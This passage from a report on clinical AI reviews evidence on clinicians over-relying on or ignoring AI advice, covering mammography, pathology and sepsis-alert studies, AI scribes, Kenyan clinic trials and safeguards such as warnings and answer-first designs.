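The mammography result is much smaller when measured over all cases, as in the pathology study. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the 40 test cases, so a 60-point gap in accuracy in those cases lowers average accuracy over all 40 by about 18 points. The pathology result is larger when measured only over assessments where the expert was first right and the AI wrong. If there were 140 of these among the 560 assessments, the experts gave way to the AI in 27% of them. If there were only 80, they gave way in 48%.

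The studies also compared wrong advice with different things:

| Study | Comparison | Cases counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | The same radiologists with right advice | Cases with wrong or right suggestions, separately | 37 to 60 points lower accuracy |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians without advice | Cases with biased advice | 11 points lower accuracy |
| Qazi and colleagues | Other physicians with unaltered advice | All six cases, three of them with errors | 14 points lower score |
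| Rosbach and colleagues | The same experts' earlier unaided answers | All assisted assessments | 7% wrongly switched |

None of these results can serve directly as a forecast for a hospital. A forecast needs three numbers:

**Right answers lost** = number of decisions × share in which the clinician is first right and the AI wrong × share of those in which the clinician gives way

A silent period can show how often staff are right and the tool is wrong. A before-and-after test can show how often staff give way in those cases, which is 1 − RSR. Suppose that staff will make 1,000 decisions with a tool, and that they are right and the tool is wrong in 5% of them. That puts 50 right answers at risk. If staff give way in 35% of those cases, as in the dermatology study, they will lose about 18 right answers. The study's confidence interval gives a range of roughly 11 to 25.

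The forecast assumes that people respond to rare errors as they do to frequent ones. If frequent errors make people suspicious, staff could be more likely to follow each piece of wrong advice in practice than in experiments with many planted errors, even though they will encounter wrong advice less often.

### Experience and time pressure

More experienced clinicians were misled less often in most of these studies, but the size of the difference varied widely. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the internal and emergency physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Each person saw only two such cases, so these percentages are a rough guide to individual habits. Within each group, none of the measured characteristics predicted who would be misled.

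The mammography experiment found a large effect even among very experienced radiologists. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of scans of the brain's arteries, did not find one in that group. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 scans unremarkable, compared with 19 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Some of the false alarms marked harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which a specialist may recognise at once. The study had only nine readers, so it cannot show that specialists are immune to automation bias.

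Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, reported the sharpest contrast. Their software highlights behaviour in a child's medical notes and suggests whether the child meets the criteria for autism. When its suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. But the published percentages imply that trainees made only four of these decisions and trained clinicians six. Both groups reported high confidence whether the software was right or wrong, so asking clinicians how sure they were would not have revealed the mistakes.

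Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI fell with years of practice. On the scale from 0 to 1, experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Experts who felt confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less. Lower reliance helps only when the AI is wrong, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced staff may also neglect good advice. A hospital should therefore report results for junior and senior staff separately, and should not assume that a senior doctor who signs off on a case will catch a tool's mistakes.

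The pathology study also tested time pressure by giving experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. They wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The identical counts do not rule out an effect. Even if every assessment were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be more than 50% higher under time pressure than without it.

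The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but they did not test the difference statistically. Each group had 19 answers that varied widely, and a rough calculation gives a margin of error of 12 points, larger than the 8.4-point difference.

The evidence is firmer across all the assisted images, where the average reliance score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a change unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). Experts under time pressure moved further towards the AI's estimate, and a bigger move does more harm when that estimate is badly wrong. Pathologists normally work through a long list of specimens without a countdown on each one, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a busy laboratory.

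### Unedited text in AI-drafted notes

Experiments plant errors or select cases, so they may not show what clinicians do with AI output in ordinary work. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) followed 1,868 physicians in a six-hospital US network that gave them access to the AI scribe Abridge at different times. Physicians left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unedited.

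That figure covers only the drafts that physicians kept, which were between 24% and 29% of the total. If the kept and discarded drafts were of similar length, only about a quarter of the scribe's text went into patients' records unchanged. Physicians may have discarded many of the worst drafts before anyone measured how much they edited.

Acceptance also rose with experience. Compared with a physician's first month of access, the share of text left unedited was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve. In primary care, the increase after six to twelve months was 30.5 points. A share that starts at 80% cannot rise that much, and the monthly averages stayed broadly level, so the estimates probably also reflect physicians who began using the scribe some time after they gained access. Physicians did come to use the scribe more, but it is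 uncertain how much less they edited each note.

Aslim and colleagues describe a pattern of "deepening reliance", but they did not measure how many errors the notes contained, so the pattern does not establish over-reliance. Suppose a scribe drafts 1,000 sentences, of which 40 are wrong, and a physician edits 150. The acceptance rate is 85% whether the physician corrected all 40 errors or only changed the style of 150 accurate sentences and signed every error. A missing allergy is even harder to detect from the acceptance rate, because there is no sentence to edit.

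Rising acceptance could also have harmless causes. Physicians recorded about three more minutes of audio per note after six to twelve months, so they may have learned to say aloud the details the scribe needed for the note. The developer may also have improved the software, or the mix of patients and physicians using it may have changed. Any of these could make less editing appropriate, but acceptance would rise in the same way if physicians had stopped reading carefully.

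To tell these apart, a hospital needs to compare a sample of drafts and signed notes with the original conversations, then count how many errors the physician corrected. Repeating the count after several months would show whether physicians were checking less carefully. Abridge displays the transcript beside the draft, but the sampling has to be prompt because the network in this study kept recordings and transcripts for only 30 days.

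### When no warning appears

Most of the experiments above gave clinicians a wrong answer to accept or reject, so they provide much less evidence about omission errors. Only one of the nine main studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* appraised directly tested how clinicians respond when a tool fails to flag a disease.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The investigators deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

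For the 14 cancers that the tool left unmarked, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Readers also moved their gaze around these images slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it.

When using the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom it had flagged, up from 21% when they worked alone. Automation bias would predict a decrease. The tool scored each mark out of 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more, so a low score may have reassured some readers.

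Readers may instead have simply become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also lead to fewer cancers found and fewer healthy women recalled. Given the size of the fall, the lack of marks probably contributed to the missed cancers, but it is impossible to tell how much from this design, because all the readers worked without AI first and no group read the mammograms twice unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study and reports that its investigators urge caution in interpreting the results.

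Evidence from routine screening is more reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. If the AI had caused many more omission errors, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. The AI may still have led radiologists to overlook some cancers, because the rate also reflects those it helped them find. But the result does show that screening can be safe overall even if radiologists become much less likely to catch the cancers the AI misses, provided those misses are rare enough.

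That condition does not hold for every tool. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a widely used sepsis model from Epic missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Those misses gave staff many chances to be falsely reassured when no alert appeared, but the study measured the model's accuracy, not whether nurses checked unflagged patients less often. To find out, a hospital could compare how often staff assess such patients before and after it introduces a score, ideally using similar wards without the score as a comparison group.

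## Finding out when clinicians ignore correct advice

Clinicians often dismiss most of the alerts they receive, and they are often right to. Only dismissing correct advice that somebody needed to act on counts as under-reliance. A hospital can't identify these cases from the software's log, so it has to check what happened to the patients.

### Why ignoring most alerts can be correct

In the earlier false-alarm example, 20 of 1,000 patients on a ward were going to deteriorate, and only 16 of the 114 alerts were right, or 14%. That score had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged) of 90%. The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV):

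**PPV** = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition or will develop it. In an intensive care unit where 10% of patients will deteriorate, the same score would correctly flag 80 patients and wrongly flag 90 per 1,000, so 47% of its alerts would be right. Staff who move between the two units could reasonably treat the same alert differently.

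Whether staff should ignore an alert with a PPV of 14% also depends on what they are supposed to do about it. There are about six false alerts for every true one, so responding to all of them makes sense only if the benefit of responding to one true alert outweighs the burden and harm of responding to six false ones. That is easily the case for a two-minute look at the patient, but may not be for a course of antibiotics.

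Like the override rate, the action rate (the share of alerts acted on) doesn't show whether staff act on the right alerts. Suppose 16 of the 114 alerts are for patients who are really deteriorating, and nurses act on 16 alerts, for an override rate of 86%. They could reach all 16 of those patients, but if they picked alerts at random, they would reach about two and miss 14.

A widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, comes close to this example. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 Boston-area hospital stays during which the second version of Epic's sepsis model ran silently. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%.

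Those figures count each stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. This is probably closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

### How accurate Epic's sepsis alerts are

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, found that the first version of Epic's model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

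The second version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems, using 227,091 patient encounters. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version's PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. The second version caught cases a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis, for example by ordering antibiotics or a blood culture.

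Even so, staff would need to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from a score of 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copies another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts, or miss far more patients, than it expects.

Clinicians could see the second version's alerts during the evaluation, which may have made it look better than it was. Researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the second version was introduced, so this effect was probably small.

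An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that a critical meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, and pointed to the new validation. Accuracy has improved, but false alerts remain a problem. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Why staff stop acting on alerts

**Too many alerts** wear staff down, a problem known as alert fatigue. Muting the software for a few hours after each alert reduces the number of alerts but can hide the ones that matter. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, muted the model when a warning would have been useful.

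**Late alerts** repeat what staff already know. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried on a bone marrow transplant unit. Managers told nurses it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit and a union representative, objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, after signs like slurred speech. The hospital stopped using the sensor after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster than the device did.

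Visible errors reduce trust in a tool even if they are rare. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the advice of AI Consult, an LLM adviser used in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged that 99% of its responses followed local guidelines. Yet in a separate study, clinicians there said they lost confidence when the tool suggested, for example, a drug that was unavailable. A clinician can spot an unavailable drug at once, but may never learn that a suggestion they ignored was right.

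It is hard to say how much advice clinicians ignore for this reason. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that only 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people about it. Their answers may not match their behavior, since a clinician may report little trust but still follow the advice, or report a lot but be too busy to read it.

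**Unclear responsibility** can leave an alert unanswered because each person assumes someone else will deal with it. Before the BioButton trial, nurses asked how quickly they had to respond, and Beebe says managers had few clear answers. But a strict rule has drawbacks too. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, bedside staff must assess every alert from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half are false and says the checks take nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk.

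### Who responded to the TREWS alert

Heavy alert fatigue is avoidable. Starting in 2018, Johns Hopkins introduced a sepsis alert called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five hospitals. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of its alerts, and quotes the researchers as saying that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45%.

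Over two years, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters, including 82% of those with sepsis. A doctor or advanced practitioner evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Evaluating an alert meant recording whether they thought the patient had sepsis, so the 89% doesn't measure how often clinicians acted on alerts. Clinicians agreed with 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and with 71% of those for patients who met the criteria for sepsis.

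When a patient had sepsis, emergency department staff were 22% more likely to respond to the alert within three hours, as were clinicians who had recently used the tool. Clinicians were less likely to respond when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. The alert appeared as an icon in the patient list, not a pop-up that interrupted work, and nurses could screen it before passing it to a doctor. The developers trained staff before launch and sent weekly emails about how the alerts were performing. Any of these measures could have helped, but nobody tested them separately.

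Patients with sepsis received their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner, after adjustment for other factors, when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not respond in time. Freethink reports that mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms with prompt confirmation. These comparisons don't prove that responding saved lives, because clinicians may have been quickest to confirm the most obvious cases, which they would have treated promptly without an alert. Johns Hopkins also has a financial stake in the company that licenses the system.

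### Separating harmful overrides from justified ones

To judge an override, reviewers need to know whether the patient developed the condition within the period the alert covered, and whether staff were already treating it.

| What happened after the override | Provisional judgement |
|---|---|
| The patient did not develop the condition | Justified |
| The patient developed it, but treatment had begun before the alert | Redundant alert |
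| The patient developed it, and the override delayed treatment | Harmful |
| The patient developed it long after the period the alert covered | Probably justified |

The TREWS researchers used a similar method. They excluded patients who already had an antibiotic order when the alert appeared. To be more confident that the remaining patients had sepsis, they counted a dismissal as wrong only if the patient later received antibiotics for at least four days, or until death or transfer. Clinicians evaluated 2,463 such alerts within three hours and dismissed 712 (29%).

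Clinicians dismissed alerts more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis, and during evening and night shifts. The first pattern is worrying because an alert is most useful when the illness isn't obvious. But some of these dismissals may have been reasonable given the evidence clinicians had at the time. Reviewers should therefore check what the record contained when the alert appeared before they look at the outcome.

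A definition of illness that depends on treatment can hide the worst overrides. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Under that definition, if a nurse dismisses a correct alert and nobody suspects infection, the patient is recorded as not having had sepsis and the override looks justified. Reviewers should also read the notes of patients who died, went to intensive care or returned to hospital unexpectedly after an override.

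The recommended treatment can be wrong even when the diagnosis is correct. Scientific American describes an elderly woman with low blood pressure who set off a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital. The charge nurse followed protocol and told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid. A doctor ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart was justified in refusing the fluids even if she did have sepsis, but reviewers who checked only the diagnosis would then have classed his refusal as a harmful override.

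Later tests can also mislead. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers more than 100,000 scans read with an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved the clots. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Without a reliable check on each case, we can't tell whether that fall reflects less under-reliance, more over-reliance or both.

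Reviewers can find harmful overrides more quickly by starting with every patient who deteriorated and looking back for an ignored alert than by sampling overrides at random. Suppose staff act on 40 of the 114 alerts in the ward example, including 12 of the 16 true ones. Only four of the 74 alerts they ignore are true, so a random sample of 20 ignored alerts would contain about one true alert. A random sample is still useful for estimating how many overrides were justified.

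### When people with AI do worse than the AI alone

Experiments can measure under-reliance more directly because investigators know the right answers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first published in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and extra information about the patient for others. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, an error known as automation neglect, and also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

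Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then gives a result that is nine times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without. If the radiologist's estimate and the AI's result rest on separate evidence, the odds should rise ninefold to 9 to 4, a chance of 69%. A radiologist who gives the result half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only three (the square root of nine) and reaches 43%.

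However, the radiologist and the AI usually look at the same image. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI's result adds less new evidence and the odds should rise less than ninefold. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more might correct the first mistake but make the second worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless both mistakes can be corrected, assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI is usually better than having a radiologist use the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found automation neglect.

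The best-known example with an LLM is the GPT-4 trial described earlier (Goh and colleagues, 2024). The model alone far outscored the physicians, whether or not they had access to it. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the difference between the two groups of physicians was not statistically significant, and summarises two later trials. In Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. In Everett and colleagues' 2026 trial, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians working with AI can therefore do better than physicians alone, but neither later trial showed that they reliably do better than the AI alone.

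In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write treatment plans for complex lung cancer and scored the plans out of 100 against requirements set by senior specialists. Physicians averaged 53.4 points unaided, 61.1 with reference material from the AI system's knowledge base and 66.3 with the system itself. The system's own plans scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it on the same cases.

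This suggests that physicians left a lot of good advice unused, but the gap doesn't measure under-reliance alone. The score depends on how many of the specialists' requirements a plan mentions, so a busy physician may lose points for leaving out a step that seems obvious. Wang and colleagues had also developed the system they were testing. In the 2024 trial, physicians may have ignored GPT-4's good answers or never asked the right questions. RAIR separates these explanations better because it counts only cases where the physician first gave a wrong answer and then saw correct advice.

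### Both errors in the same clinics

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians rely on AI too much or too little. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise neglect of AI advice, while most of the experiments with planted errors focus on automation bias. Part of the disagreement comes from study design, because a study that tests only wrong advice cannot detect under-reliance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, told Radiology Today that radiologists make both mistakes. In an RSNA press release (2025), he describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" and, with the cardiologist Eric Topol, argues for giving radiologists and AI separate tasks.

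The Kenyan clinics provide unusually clear evidence of both errors in one workplace. Most of their clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. In 2024, clinicians could press a button to get advice from AI Consult, which then ran on GPT-4o. The review by Agweyu and colleagues covered 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested this advice. In 62% of those visits, the clinicians did not change their notes in response.

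Clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice in 362 visits, and removed or reduced a risk because of the advice in another 118. So they followed helpful advice in about a quarter of these 480 visits (Agweyu and colleagues report 22%). The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and at least part of that advice appeared in the final notes for 67 of them (58%). Follow-up found that no patients were harmed as a result.

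Clinicians were recorded as following bad advice at more than twice the rate of good advice, but the two rates are not comparable. Helpful advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed a risky plan. Some of the harmful advice endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so a clinician could "adopt" it by doing nothing. Comparing clinicians' decisions before and after they saw the advice would separate these cases from those in which they changed their minds.

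The clinics later took part in a cluster-randomised trial that did report how often clinicians followed the tool's advice (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, which checked their notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

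The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Only 82 alerts received a neutral or unsafe rating, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses involved sound advice. Most of these were probably cases of under-reliance, although a clinical officer may have followed some of the advice without writing it down. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so these figures do not measure how often a green signal falsely reassured someone.

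Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a very similar tool. Ignored advice may have limited the benefit in the trial, but failures were already so rare that even perfect use might have made little measurable difference.

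Which error is more common also depends on whether one counts cases or compares rates. In the 2024 records, clinicians ignored helpful advice in 362 cases and adopted harmful advice in 67, mainly because the tool was usually right. If clinicians' habits stayed the same, harmful advice would have to become more than five times as common before the two numbers matched. A bad software update could cause such an increase. Severity also matters, because a single dangerous prescription can do more harm than several missed improvements. A hospital should therefore track the two errors separately and record how serious each one was.

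## Choosing safeguards against over-reliance

A safeguard should help clinicians reject a tool's wrong advice without also making them reject its correct advice. Few of the safeguards researchers have tested clearly do this. Some mainly make clinicians more reluctant to follow the tool, which does harm if the tool is usually right. Many also take up staff time.

### Training

A hospital can teach clinicians how a model fails before deploying it, in the hope that they will watch for those failures. There is little evidence that this works. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the trial in Pakistan, where physicians scored lower when given flawed advice, despite having taken a 20-hour course.

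*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. One found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it. Two others looked at whether clinicians who knew more about AI made better decisions with it. One found no effect, and the other found that they made worse decisions.

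A 20-hour course for 100 physicians also takes up 2,000 hours of clinical time. Feedback might achieve more in less time, but none of the 45 studies told clinicians how well they had used a tool's advice. A hospital that has run a before-and-after test could easily give such feedback by showing each clinician the correct answers they abandoned and the good advice they rejected.

### Advice before or after the clinician's own answer

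Next, a hospital has to decide when to show the AI's advice. If clinicians answer first, the AI can't anchor their initial answer, and any disagreement is easy to see. But the veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI even when it was right, so the delay may also lead clinicians to reject some good advice.

In 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared consulting AI before and after answering a case. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google or PubMed, then pasted their answers into the system and kept or revised them. The system could also compare the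 physician's reasoning with its own and criticise both.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone appears to be the median of 89.5% rounded up. Physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone by either figure.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. They also spent less time on each case, 631 seconds compared with 688. The time difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the investigators excluded six physicians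 who had not followed the instructions. For a physician with 20 such cases a day, saving 92 seconds on each would add up to about half an hour.

These results do not show that advice should always come first. The investigators planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about over-reliance. The 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from reconsidering the cases. After seeing the AI's opinion, these physicians improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

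In the second-opinion design, the physician's answer also influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases. When the AI went first, its list fully matched the diagnoses from a comparable second-opinion case only 3% of the time. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is little use as a check, so a hospital that wants clinicians to answer first should have the software generate its own answer before it receives theirs.

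### Warnings and confidence ratings

A warning shown beside the advice should direct a clinician's attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested this in a randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

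The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light.

According to the trial's registry entry, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings. One of these models had also supplied the recommendation. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

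Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This result is encouraging, but the interval includes benefits too small to matter much.

The trial's abstract reports one score for all six cases, so it does not show whether scores changed on the three cases with correct advice. If those scores stayed the same, the cues raised scores on the three cases with flawed advice by about 15 points. With a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, the same effect would raise the average score by less than 1 point. But if the cues also made physicians doubt correct advice, and this lowered their scores on those cases by 5 points, the gain on the cases with flawed advice would have been about 20 points. With the same tool, the cues would then lower the average score by almost 4 points.

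The trial tested the two cues together, so it is also unclear which one helped. They may have worked against each other, because one study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that showing clinicians a tool's performance figures increased their trust in it. Separating the effects would take at least two more groups, each given a different one of the two cues.

The traffic light may also work less well on errors that a model makes on its own. The investigators inserted the errors they tested, and other LLMs may detect those more easily than errors they would also make. If all three models give the same wrong answer with high confidence, the light will be green. In another study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the AI was highly certain. Before relying on such a rating, a hospital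 should use a silent period to count how many wrong recommendations would have received a green light.

**The wording of a warning** can also affect how often people follow wrong AI advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked university students to diagnose a fictitious disease from the colours in tissue images. Students followed wrong advice less often when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. In a third, however, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

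The students were not clinicians, and the task was easy to do without help, so they lost little by rejecting the AI's advice. Still, changing "80% correct" to "20% wrong" takes almost no effort, so a hospital could reasonably try it and check that staff continue to accept good advice.

**Explanations** are less dependable. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, as supportive-looking citations did in the dermatology study. The review is a limited guide to hospital practice because only two of its 45 studies took place in real clinical settings and only three tested LLMs.

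**Hiding doubtful advice** is a more drastic option. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this using emergency department records from two US hospitals. A second model flagged predictions as likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the software withheld them. When the prediction model was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians with the filtered predictions did better than clinicians alone.

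No clinicians took part in the simulation. It assumed that they would always accept a warning about certain high-risk patients, such as the elderly, would accept 20% of warnings about others, and would never accept a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. Real clinicians may behave differently, particularly if they notice that some scores are missing.

Hiding advice also reduces coverage, possibly more for some groups of patients than others. If a hospital withholds doubtful scores, the screen should display "no reliable score" rather than a blank, so that staff do not take a blank as reassurance.

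### Making clinicians commit, wait or ask

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. They may have to enter their own answer, wait for a set time or click to see the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested all three with people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

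| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing substantially reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was roughly 72% with immediate advice and 67% with cognitive forcing. Participants did better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but did worse on the other three-quarters, which cancelled most of the gain.

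No forcing design did significantly better than the others, so a hospital has little reason to choose the 30-second wait, which would take up 20 minutes of a shift with 40 decisions. Staff satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to choose, because participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

A test in medicine was more discouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. In the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. Half the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

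Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. The first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, but many participants changed a right answer when the AI disagreed.

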